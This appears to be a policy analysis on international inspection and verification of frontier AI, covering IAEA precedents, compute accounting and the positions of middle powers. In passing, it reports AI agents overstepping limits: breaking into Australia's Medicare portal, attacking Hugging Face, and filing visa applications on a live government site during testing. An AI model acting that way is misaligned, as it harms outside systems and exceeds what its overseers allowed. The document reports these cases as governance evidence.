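The IAEA was founded in 1957, but most of its inspections stem from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The state then declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, check the state's records against what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Most states have also accepted an additional protocol that helps inspectors look for undeclared material.

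If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

IAEA inspections depend on the consent of the inspected state. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few weeks later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so inspectors see only the facilities those countries have agreed to open. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, also choose which civilian sites to open to inspection.

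The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, whereas middle powers would want an AI agency to check the two countries that lead in AI. This makes the IAEA a less encouraging precedent than it first appears.

Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, makes a good case for an international agency. Britain and the United States already test frontier models through voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance. No UN body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and few countries could afford to build an institute like Britain's. He expects developers to see some benefit in cooperating, because a test by a respected body gives them a credential. That argument is stronger for tests of finished models than for inspections of computing records, because companies have less to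 gain from those inspections.

### What an AI inspector would check

| | Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is declared | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | AI chips and data centres, large training runs, safety test results |
| What inspectors check | Records, quantities, samples, camera footage | Chip counts, power use, samples of the training work, repeat tests of the model |
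| Who must consent | The inspected state | The developer's home government, and any country that hosts its data centres |
| What follows a breach | Referral to the Board, then the Security Council | No procedure yet; the United States or China could veto action by the Council |

The developer would have to agree as well, unless its government passed a law requiring it to admit inspectors.

Of the three declarations, test results are the easiest to check. To check what a company has trained, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would have to account for the use of every data centre they know about and establish that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips.

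For known data centres, the paper describes a method that resembles nuclear accounting. The developer declares what its chips did. Physically secured chips then check the declaration, for instance by repeating some of the work, while power meters or other sensors help estimate how much work the data centre did in total. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the power readings suggest the chips were busy throughout but the developer can account for only 5 million chip-hours, the inspectors would ask about the other 2.2 million. Chips could also record their own activity for confidential analysis, but owners might have to replace any chips that lacked adequate security.

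Hidden data centres are a problem mainly if they are large. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. Newer chips are faster, but exempting small sites from inspection would still be tempting.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that monitoring only large sites may not work, because developers can combine several small sites for one training run and better algorithms reduce the amount of computing a model needs. Even sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips might therefore need monitoring.

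Some checks could begin much sooner than others:

| Check | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Repeat the developer's safety tests | Possible now with access to the model |
| Count chips at a declared site, read records, question staff | Possible now with consent |
| Limit the connections between chips to prevent large training runs | Probably possible with existing technology, but with many drawbacks |
| Use secure hardware to establish what chips are computing | Needs at least two years of development |
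| Rule out hidden or scattered training | Difficult, and harder as training methods improve |

The third check relies on the fact that chips must exchange much more data to train a large model together than to answer users' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, would let its inspection body limit data exchange between chips. It cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent for close monitoring. But the treaty would also prohibit large-scale training, which goes well beyond what the September leaders requested.

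The two-year estimate for secure hardware dates from June 2025, so a project that started then would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest. Some of the methods would work only for today's kind of language model.

Chip monitoring would probably not have revealed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because a power reading looks much the same whether an agent is reading a public website or entering a private system. Inspectors would have needed the agent's records, which OpenAI held.

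### From an agency to a framework

In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The same month, British newspapers reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hoped London would host a similar global AI regulator.

In September 2023, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden instead said the UK's AI task force could become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer", according to *AI poses 'bracing test' to multilateral system, says UK deputy prime minister*, a Financial Times article reposted by TodayHeadline. But the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the task force, had no authority from other countries. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, which reviews research but does not carry out inspections.

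The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international AI agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, but decided not to recommend one at that stage. Its members thought states might later need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Meanwhile they proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

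The Advisory Body's caution is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Supporters of an agency can cite the 2026 break-ins by AI agents as evidence that the risks have become more serious, and computing power is already concentrated in a few companies.

Guterres has nevertheless become more cautious about what form an institution should take. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, he called on states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wanted independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, but through compatible national approaches rather than a single approach for every country. Either an agency or a group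 of national institutes could provide this oversight.

At the closing press conference, Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

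### What governments have said

The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing Politico, reports in *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* that Stubb personally prefers a new IAEA-like body within the UN. He added that governments should keep their options open, so that nobody would reject the idea only because it came under the UN. The G7 and G20 have no inspectors, but Støre told Politico he would be encouraged if the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency took up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

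The positions of the other six governments vary:

| Government | Statement closest to the subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "independent verification", perhaps by experts inside laboratories | 30 November 2026 |
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a "technology stability" board | 14 September 2026 |
| France | President Emmanuel Macron wants an "international organisation" for AI | 25 September 2026 |
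| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favours more exchanges on evaluating risks | 9 November 2026 |
| Singapore | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed the Call to explore an institution that could "enable verification" | 21 September 2026 |
| South Korea | Not among the first signatories of the September Call or the Paris Call; neither absence establishes its view of an agency | – |

Burnham's idea is the closest of these to inspection. He told MPs that the experts who check on developers could be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Experts working inside a laboratory could see far more than a tester who receives a finished model. But Burnham did not say who would employ them, whether a company could refuse them, or whether a foreign government could send its own. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also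 offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is closer to Dowden's 2023 idea than to an international agency.

Burnham called Norway's proposal welcome but did not sign the September Call at its launch. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that former minister Darren Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington, partly because the institute has special access to American models. If Jones was right, the access that makes Britain useful to an international inspection system also gives it a reason to be careful about supporting one. The dispute over that access became public within days.

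On 12 November, the British and Norwegian AI ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation on testing and to look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* does not include an inspection agency among the areas for cooperation.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a different model, a body like the Financial Stability Board, in a Bloomberg interview reported in Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA*. The board monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations, but it relies on its members to act and cannot compel a bank to disclose its records. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants the new body to evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7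 to set up AI safety organization*. The new body would then deal more directly with developers than the board does with banks, but Solomon's reported remarks did not explain how it would obtain the models.

Carney also raised AI with Chinese President Xi Jinping on 17 November. Canada said the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but it named no mechanism or timetable. AFP reported that Carney had proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). Middle powers have rarely taken such proposals directly to Beijing.

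Macron called for an international organisation to regulate AI in a speech before Pope Leo XIV, two days after his foreign minister compared AI to the atom in the Security Council. He wanted to keep the most advanced models out of the hands of a few and to avoid losing control of the technology (Libertatea's *Emmanuel Macron a cerut crearea unei organizații internaționale pentru reglementarea AI*). Inspections would do little to achieve the first aim, which concerns who owns or can use the models. The Paris Call in November was more modest, and its common evaluation framework would build on the work of the existing network of safety institutes (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)).

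After the Paris meeting, Takaichi also cited the expertise of Japan's institute (Libnanews, *Segurança internacional da IA*, 2026). Her view that countries can oversee models in different ways would be hard to reconcile with a single inspectorate, but not with shared testing methods.

### Would inspection work?

Sceptics point out that software is much easier to copy than uranium. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material to check whether any is missing, but a thief could copy a model's weights onto a drive and leave the original in place. The usual reply is that training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide. But people can run a copy of an existing model on far fewer chips, so an agency could oversee the training of new models more easily than the use of existing ones.

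Companies also worry about their secrets. They refused to give Britain their model weights in 2023, and would hardly be more willing to show them to inspectors from dozens of countries. Better hardware might help, since a secured device could check the training records and report only whether they matched the declaration. But the company would have to trust that the device leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that the company had not tampered with it. Ordinary evaluations already lead to disputes over confidentiality. Liam Byrne, questioning Burnham in November, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

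The United States' refusal is a more serious obstacle. Stubb argues that the United States and China would both benefit from some kind of guardrails, and their agreement to notify each other of certain AI incidents slightly supports his argument. But notification leaves each government to decide what to tell the other, without the outside checks that inspection would provide.

Middle powers could try to use access to their markets to get companies to consent to inspection. In his message to the Barbados summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that developers should have to accept its principles in return for market access. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted the power to shut off an AI product to be a condition of buying it. Such conditions might persuade a company to accept outside tests, but they could not get an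 inspector into an American data centre if the US government objected.

A group of willing countries could start by inspecting data centres on their own territory, including any that American companies use. This would require only the host government's authority, and inspectors could find out which methods work. But a developer could do its most sensitive training elsewhere.

Negotiations could also take years. Shortly before the Barbados summit, talks on autonomous weapons were extended to 2028, according to an AP report cited by Berliner Zeitung. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that governments can act quickly in a crisis. It cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. But neither body had to send inspectors into private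 laboratories that the leading power wanted to protect. The article also notes that a global deal on minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States from it.

Accascina argues that waiting also carries a risk, because private agreements between developers and their home governments are becoming the normal way to oversee frontier AI. Once officials and companies are used to these agreements, they will find it easier to extend them than to build an international alternative.

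### The scientists' smaller proposal

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body that would need less access than an inspectorate. According to CNA, it would set containment standards for advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks, keep a registry of significant security incidents, and eventually publish that registry. The scientists said voluntary commitments were not enough and that developers should initially keep frontier models off external networks and under independent oversight.

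A registry would rely on someone to report each incident, so it would provide disclosure more than verification. Its staff could compare accidents from different companies, but they might never hear about one that a developer had missed or concealed. Independent overseers could help find such incidents if they had access to a company's records. CNA's report does not explain who would appoint them or what they could inspect.

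The containment standard might have prevented the Medicare breach, because a model with no outside connection cannot enter a government website. It would also have prevented the agent from doing the online research OpenAI had assigned it, so developers would have to give up some useful tests or build realistic copies of the internet.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. Governments could adopt containment standards without settling that disagreement, because the standards would require better engineering.

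## Why did middle powers mostly settle for voluntary disclosure?

Few middle powers have asked for anything as demanding as inspection. Outside the EU and South Korea, most have asked developers to publish or share information and left them free to refuse. This has at least seven plausible explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Dependence on American models and goodwill | Governments with the most access to lose make the softest requests |
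| Fear of trade retaliation | Countries that export a lot to the US, or want a trade deal with it, hold back |
| The wish to attract investment or protect home companies | Rules are mild, or home companies escape them |
| The need for American and Chinese consent | Texts are weak in large forums and firmer in small groups and national law |
| Too little technical capacity | Countries with strong testing institutes demand access, and others settle for reports |
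| A sincere belief that voluntary rules suit a fast-moving science | Governments prefer voluntary rules even when firmer ones would cost them nothing |
| Low public concern before 2026 | Requests become firmer after the incidents of that summer |

Several of these could be true at once, so the most useful cases are those that contradict one of them.

### Britain's caution

Lack of technical capacity can't explain Britain's choice. Its AI Security Institute had more money and experience than any other government evaluator, but by late 2026 it still had no legal right to test a model.

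Dependence is a better explanation, since British testing relies on the companies' consent and, as the suspension of access in September 2026 suggested, on Washington's. An Armenian-language article on the news site Mitk cites an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking as saying that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's team wanted to promote international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House. This is only one anonymous source, but former minister Darren Jones had openly offered a similar explanation. Caution also has risks, and in the same article the computer scientist Wendy Hall describes a fear that France, Canada and the EU will push Britain aside if they can.

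Britain also had trade reasons to be careful. When it agreed a technology partnership with the United States in 2025, American companies announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the deal had partly resumed, but that the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The United States was also threatening 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Fear of retaliation may have discouraged a new law for American companies, but Britain had apparently not given up either of these existing policies to complete the deal.

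Ministers instead gave the reason that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. According to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*, the government asked 19 regulators in January 2026 to publish plans for doing so, and none of the 37 bills it announced in May was about AI. Ministers may have sincerely believed in this approach, but it suits frontier models poorly, since a health regulator can question a hospital about its software but has little say over how a Californian company trained the model. The governing party had also promised binding rules in 2024. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Part of the delay may therefore have been indecision, which none of the seven explanations covers.

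### The governments that legislated

South Korea passed a law for frontier developers despite having most of Britain's reasons for caution. It relies on American models, exports a great deal to the United States and has AI companies of its own. This suggests that none of these factors was decisive.

The details of the law fit those explanations better, though they don't prove that Korea wrote it to avoid offending Washington or to spare Naver. The law's fines are very small, and the ministry has put off most investigations. Korea also chose the same threshold as California, so its safety duties add little to the burden on American developers. Most Korean models probably fall below that threshold.

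The EU set its threshold at a tenth of Korea's and allowed far larger fines. It could demand more because a developer would lose far more by leaving the European market than the Korean one. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before President Trump's second term, so its enforcement of the Act is a better test of whether it feared retaliation than its decision to adopt it. The Commission questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and others within weeks of gaining its powers in August 2026. That counts against the trade explanation, though questions are much less provocative than a fine.

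Both laws came before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so a government did not need widespread public alarm to act. The EU also acted without first building an institute like Britain's, and outside experts still consider its AI Office understaffed.

### France, Norway and Finland

France asked developers for nothing new on safety at its 2025 summit, then obtained written promises from them in November 2026. It wanted to protect Mistral and attract investment throughout, so those aims can't explain the change. Between the two events, Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and AI agents broke into real systems. France was also more willing than most to disagree with the United States. Brookings reports that France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, which the EU joined in late June 2026.

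The Paris Call was voluntary even though neither the United States nor China had to approve it. France needed the consent of the developers, who could decline to sign anything they disliked. The need for consent therefore explains the Paris Call as well as the weak summit declarations, if we count the companies' consent along with that of governments. It doesn't explain the weak General Assembly resolutions, which countries could have strengthened and passed by a vote.

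Norway and Finland have no frontier developer to protect, and they led the call for "mandatory" testing, as the explanation about home companies predicts. They had little to lose commercially but still had reasons to keep Washington's goodwill, because they use American models and belong to NATO. They also asked for evaluators to have "sufficient access", although neither has an institute the size of Britain's, which contradicts the capacity explanation. The simplest explanation for the lack of a penalty is that neither country could impose one that a large developer would notice.

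The explanation that governments sincerely preferred voluntary rules fits Japan best. Japanese companies tend to follow ministry guidance, so officials have good reason to think it works. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's openness to different forms of oversight is consistent with this explanation. But Japan depends on American technology, and a government worried about Washington's reaction could have expressed the same openness.

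### What the cases can't settle

The seven explanations are hard to separate with only about half a dozen well-documented cases. Dependence, trade and investment are especially hard to separate because all three predict caution towards the United States, and Britain, Japan and Korea are exposed to all of them. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to even a carefully framed joint effort by middle powers with restrictions on advanced chips or cloud services, trade measures on semiconductors, or pressure through security relationships. A minister has a reason to hold back whichever of these they expect.

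The events of 2026 also came too close together to tell which of them prompted governments to make firmer requests that autumn. Washington restricted models in June, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia announced the Medicare breach in September.

The American case suggests that public concern alone may not be enough to produce a law. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Yet the United States still had no federal law on frontier models. Stronger public concern in Britain or Canada before 2026 might not have produced a law there either.

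On 9 October 2026, Washington demanded incident reports from its own developers, and two days later it reportedly stopped objecting to British tests. If fear of the White House had been Britain's main restraint, ministers should then have become bolder. They did table an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, but by the end of November they had still not promised a frontier AI bill. The amendment could also have been a response to the summer's incidents, so the sequence does not isolate one cause.

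### Can outside pressure work?

The dispute over leverage is about whether middle powers could get more by pushing harder. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks they should stop trying to control how American companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a foreign law can change a developer's behaviour if officials introduce it quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians take much notice. He thinks AI now gets too much attention for that, and that if a European rule became a real burden, a developer could ask the US government to help it avoid the rule. He also gives little weight to UN appeals for "red lines" on AI, because the UN has no real power when a major power refuses to cooperate.

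Leicht thinks that pressing for safety rules also does harm, because a middle power spends influence it may need for its own security or economy. Safety advocates lose credibility at home if they seem to put a global cause above the national interest, and in the United States their ideas come to look like foreign interference. He would rather advocates helped their countries defend against misuse and secure reliable access to models. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI: the seller could raise prices, limit supply or cut them off. Its remedies include contracting with several suppliers and keeping a less advanced allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

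Advocates of a coalition agree that one country can do little. At a discussion BetaKit attended at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, and that middle powers needed to build a coalition first. Another speaker said that people working on frontier models at American companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. This is weak evidence of what those staff think, because it is a second-hand account from someone who favours a coalition.

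A coalition would have three main assets:

- **Markets:** LaForge and Orr want middle powers to make entry to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits.
- **Supply chains:** Europe, Japan and South Korea make chip-making machines, specialised materials and memory that American AI companies need. Brookings thinks this should encourage restraint on both sides, but warns against using it as a threat.
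- **Evaluators:** A shared group of testers could give smaller countries more expertise and spare developers from repeating the same tests for each government.

Much of the record from 2025 and 2026 supports Leicht. No middle power got an American developer to promise it a veto over a release. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and faced no penalty from the governments that had welcomed the Seoul commitments. Washington also showed in June that it could cut off foreign users overnight. Japan, South Korea and the EU, which have the strongest supply-chain assets, all joined Pax Silica. In a draft letter reported by Reuters and described by Brookings, the State Department tells signatories of a related American statement that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was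 a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. It is not known whether the department sent the letter.

Leicht's argument is weaker when a government wants information rather than a change in how a company trains its models. After Australia complained, OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately. The Commission can legally demand safety information from American and Chinese companies. Leicht seems to have written before the Commission gained those enforcement powers, and he concedes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective tool. He doubts the extra transparency was worth the effort, given that California already had a law of its own. That comparison leaves out Chinese developers that do little business in California, and the Commission's power to test a model itself.

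His claim that pressure costs middle powers influence is harder to judge. Britain did not sign the September Call at its launch and temporarily lost access to a model anyway, so restraint gave it little protection, though its good relations with Washington may have helped it regain access. Canada and Australia did sign, and there are no reports that Washington punished them for it, but the Call placed no binding duty on American companies.

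Nobody has yet tested the advocates' strongest claim. No group of middle powers has closed its markets to a developer that refused a safety test, and the EU had not fined a frontier developer over its safety duties by early December 2026. An EU fine would provide better evidence of how much leverage a large market has and how the United States would respond.

Some researchers would avoid the problem by having middle powers build their own frontier models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, point out that permission to use a foreign model gives a country no say in how a company trains or controls it. They propose that several countries pool their chips, energy and researchers. They admit that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and that nobody has shown that newer methods of training across many sites work at the scale of the largest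 models. Leicht told Reed in June that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need roughly three million advanced American chips. The project would therefore at first depend on the government whose influence it was meant to reduce, since Washington could refuse to export the chips or retaliate on tariffs or intelligence sharing.

### The American alternative

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for advanced AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator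 would then assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports.

This is a form of verification, since an outsider would examine the company's claims. It also covers training, when a model may still be far from release. But the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The quoted text does not provide for sharing the auditor's findings with any government, American or foreign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the way to address the risks is "still under discussion". The signatories accepted that putting the steps into law might make sense later.

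Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the American text. Microsoft later signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the American text. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both. A foreign government could therefore remind Google that it has promised an outside audit, but would have to persuade the company to share the results.

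The Trump administration then became firmer about incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, responded on 9 October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

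The task force used "must" and set a clear time for reporting, but did not announce a penalty. It warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, and it has until mid-February 2027 to make recommendations. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). In November it discussed progress on national reporting standards (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

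Middle powers had been asking for much the same thing, but the new reports would go to American officials. In the published accounts, nothing requires a company or the US government to notify a foreign victim. If an American AI agent entered another Australian portal, US officials might hear about it before Australian officials did. Australia could ask for the same report at the same time, and OpenAI could no longer easily argue that it was too early to write one. The company might still refuse because the report was confidential or because US officials had asked it to wait.

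Pressure from inside the United States could eventually help foreign governments more than their own requests do. On 18 November, California's governor released recommendations to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and to give the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). California has direct authority over many of the companies that middle powers can only ask. But these are recommendations, and Congress could override the state. AI Central reports that a federal draft bill from June would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, though its sponsors never formally introduced it.
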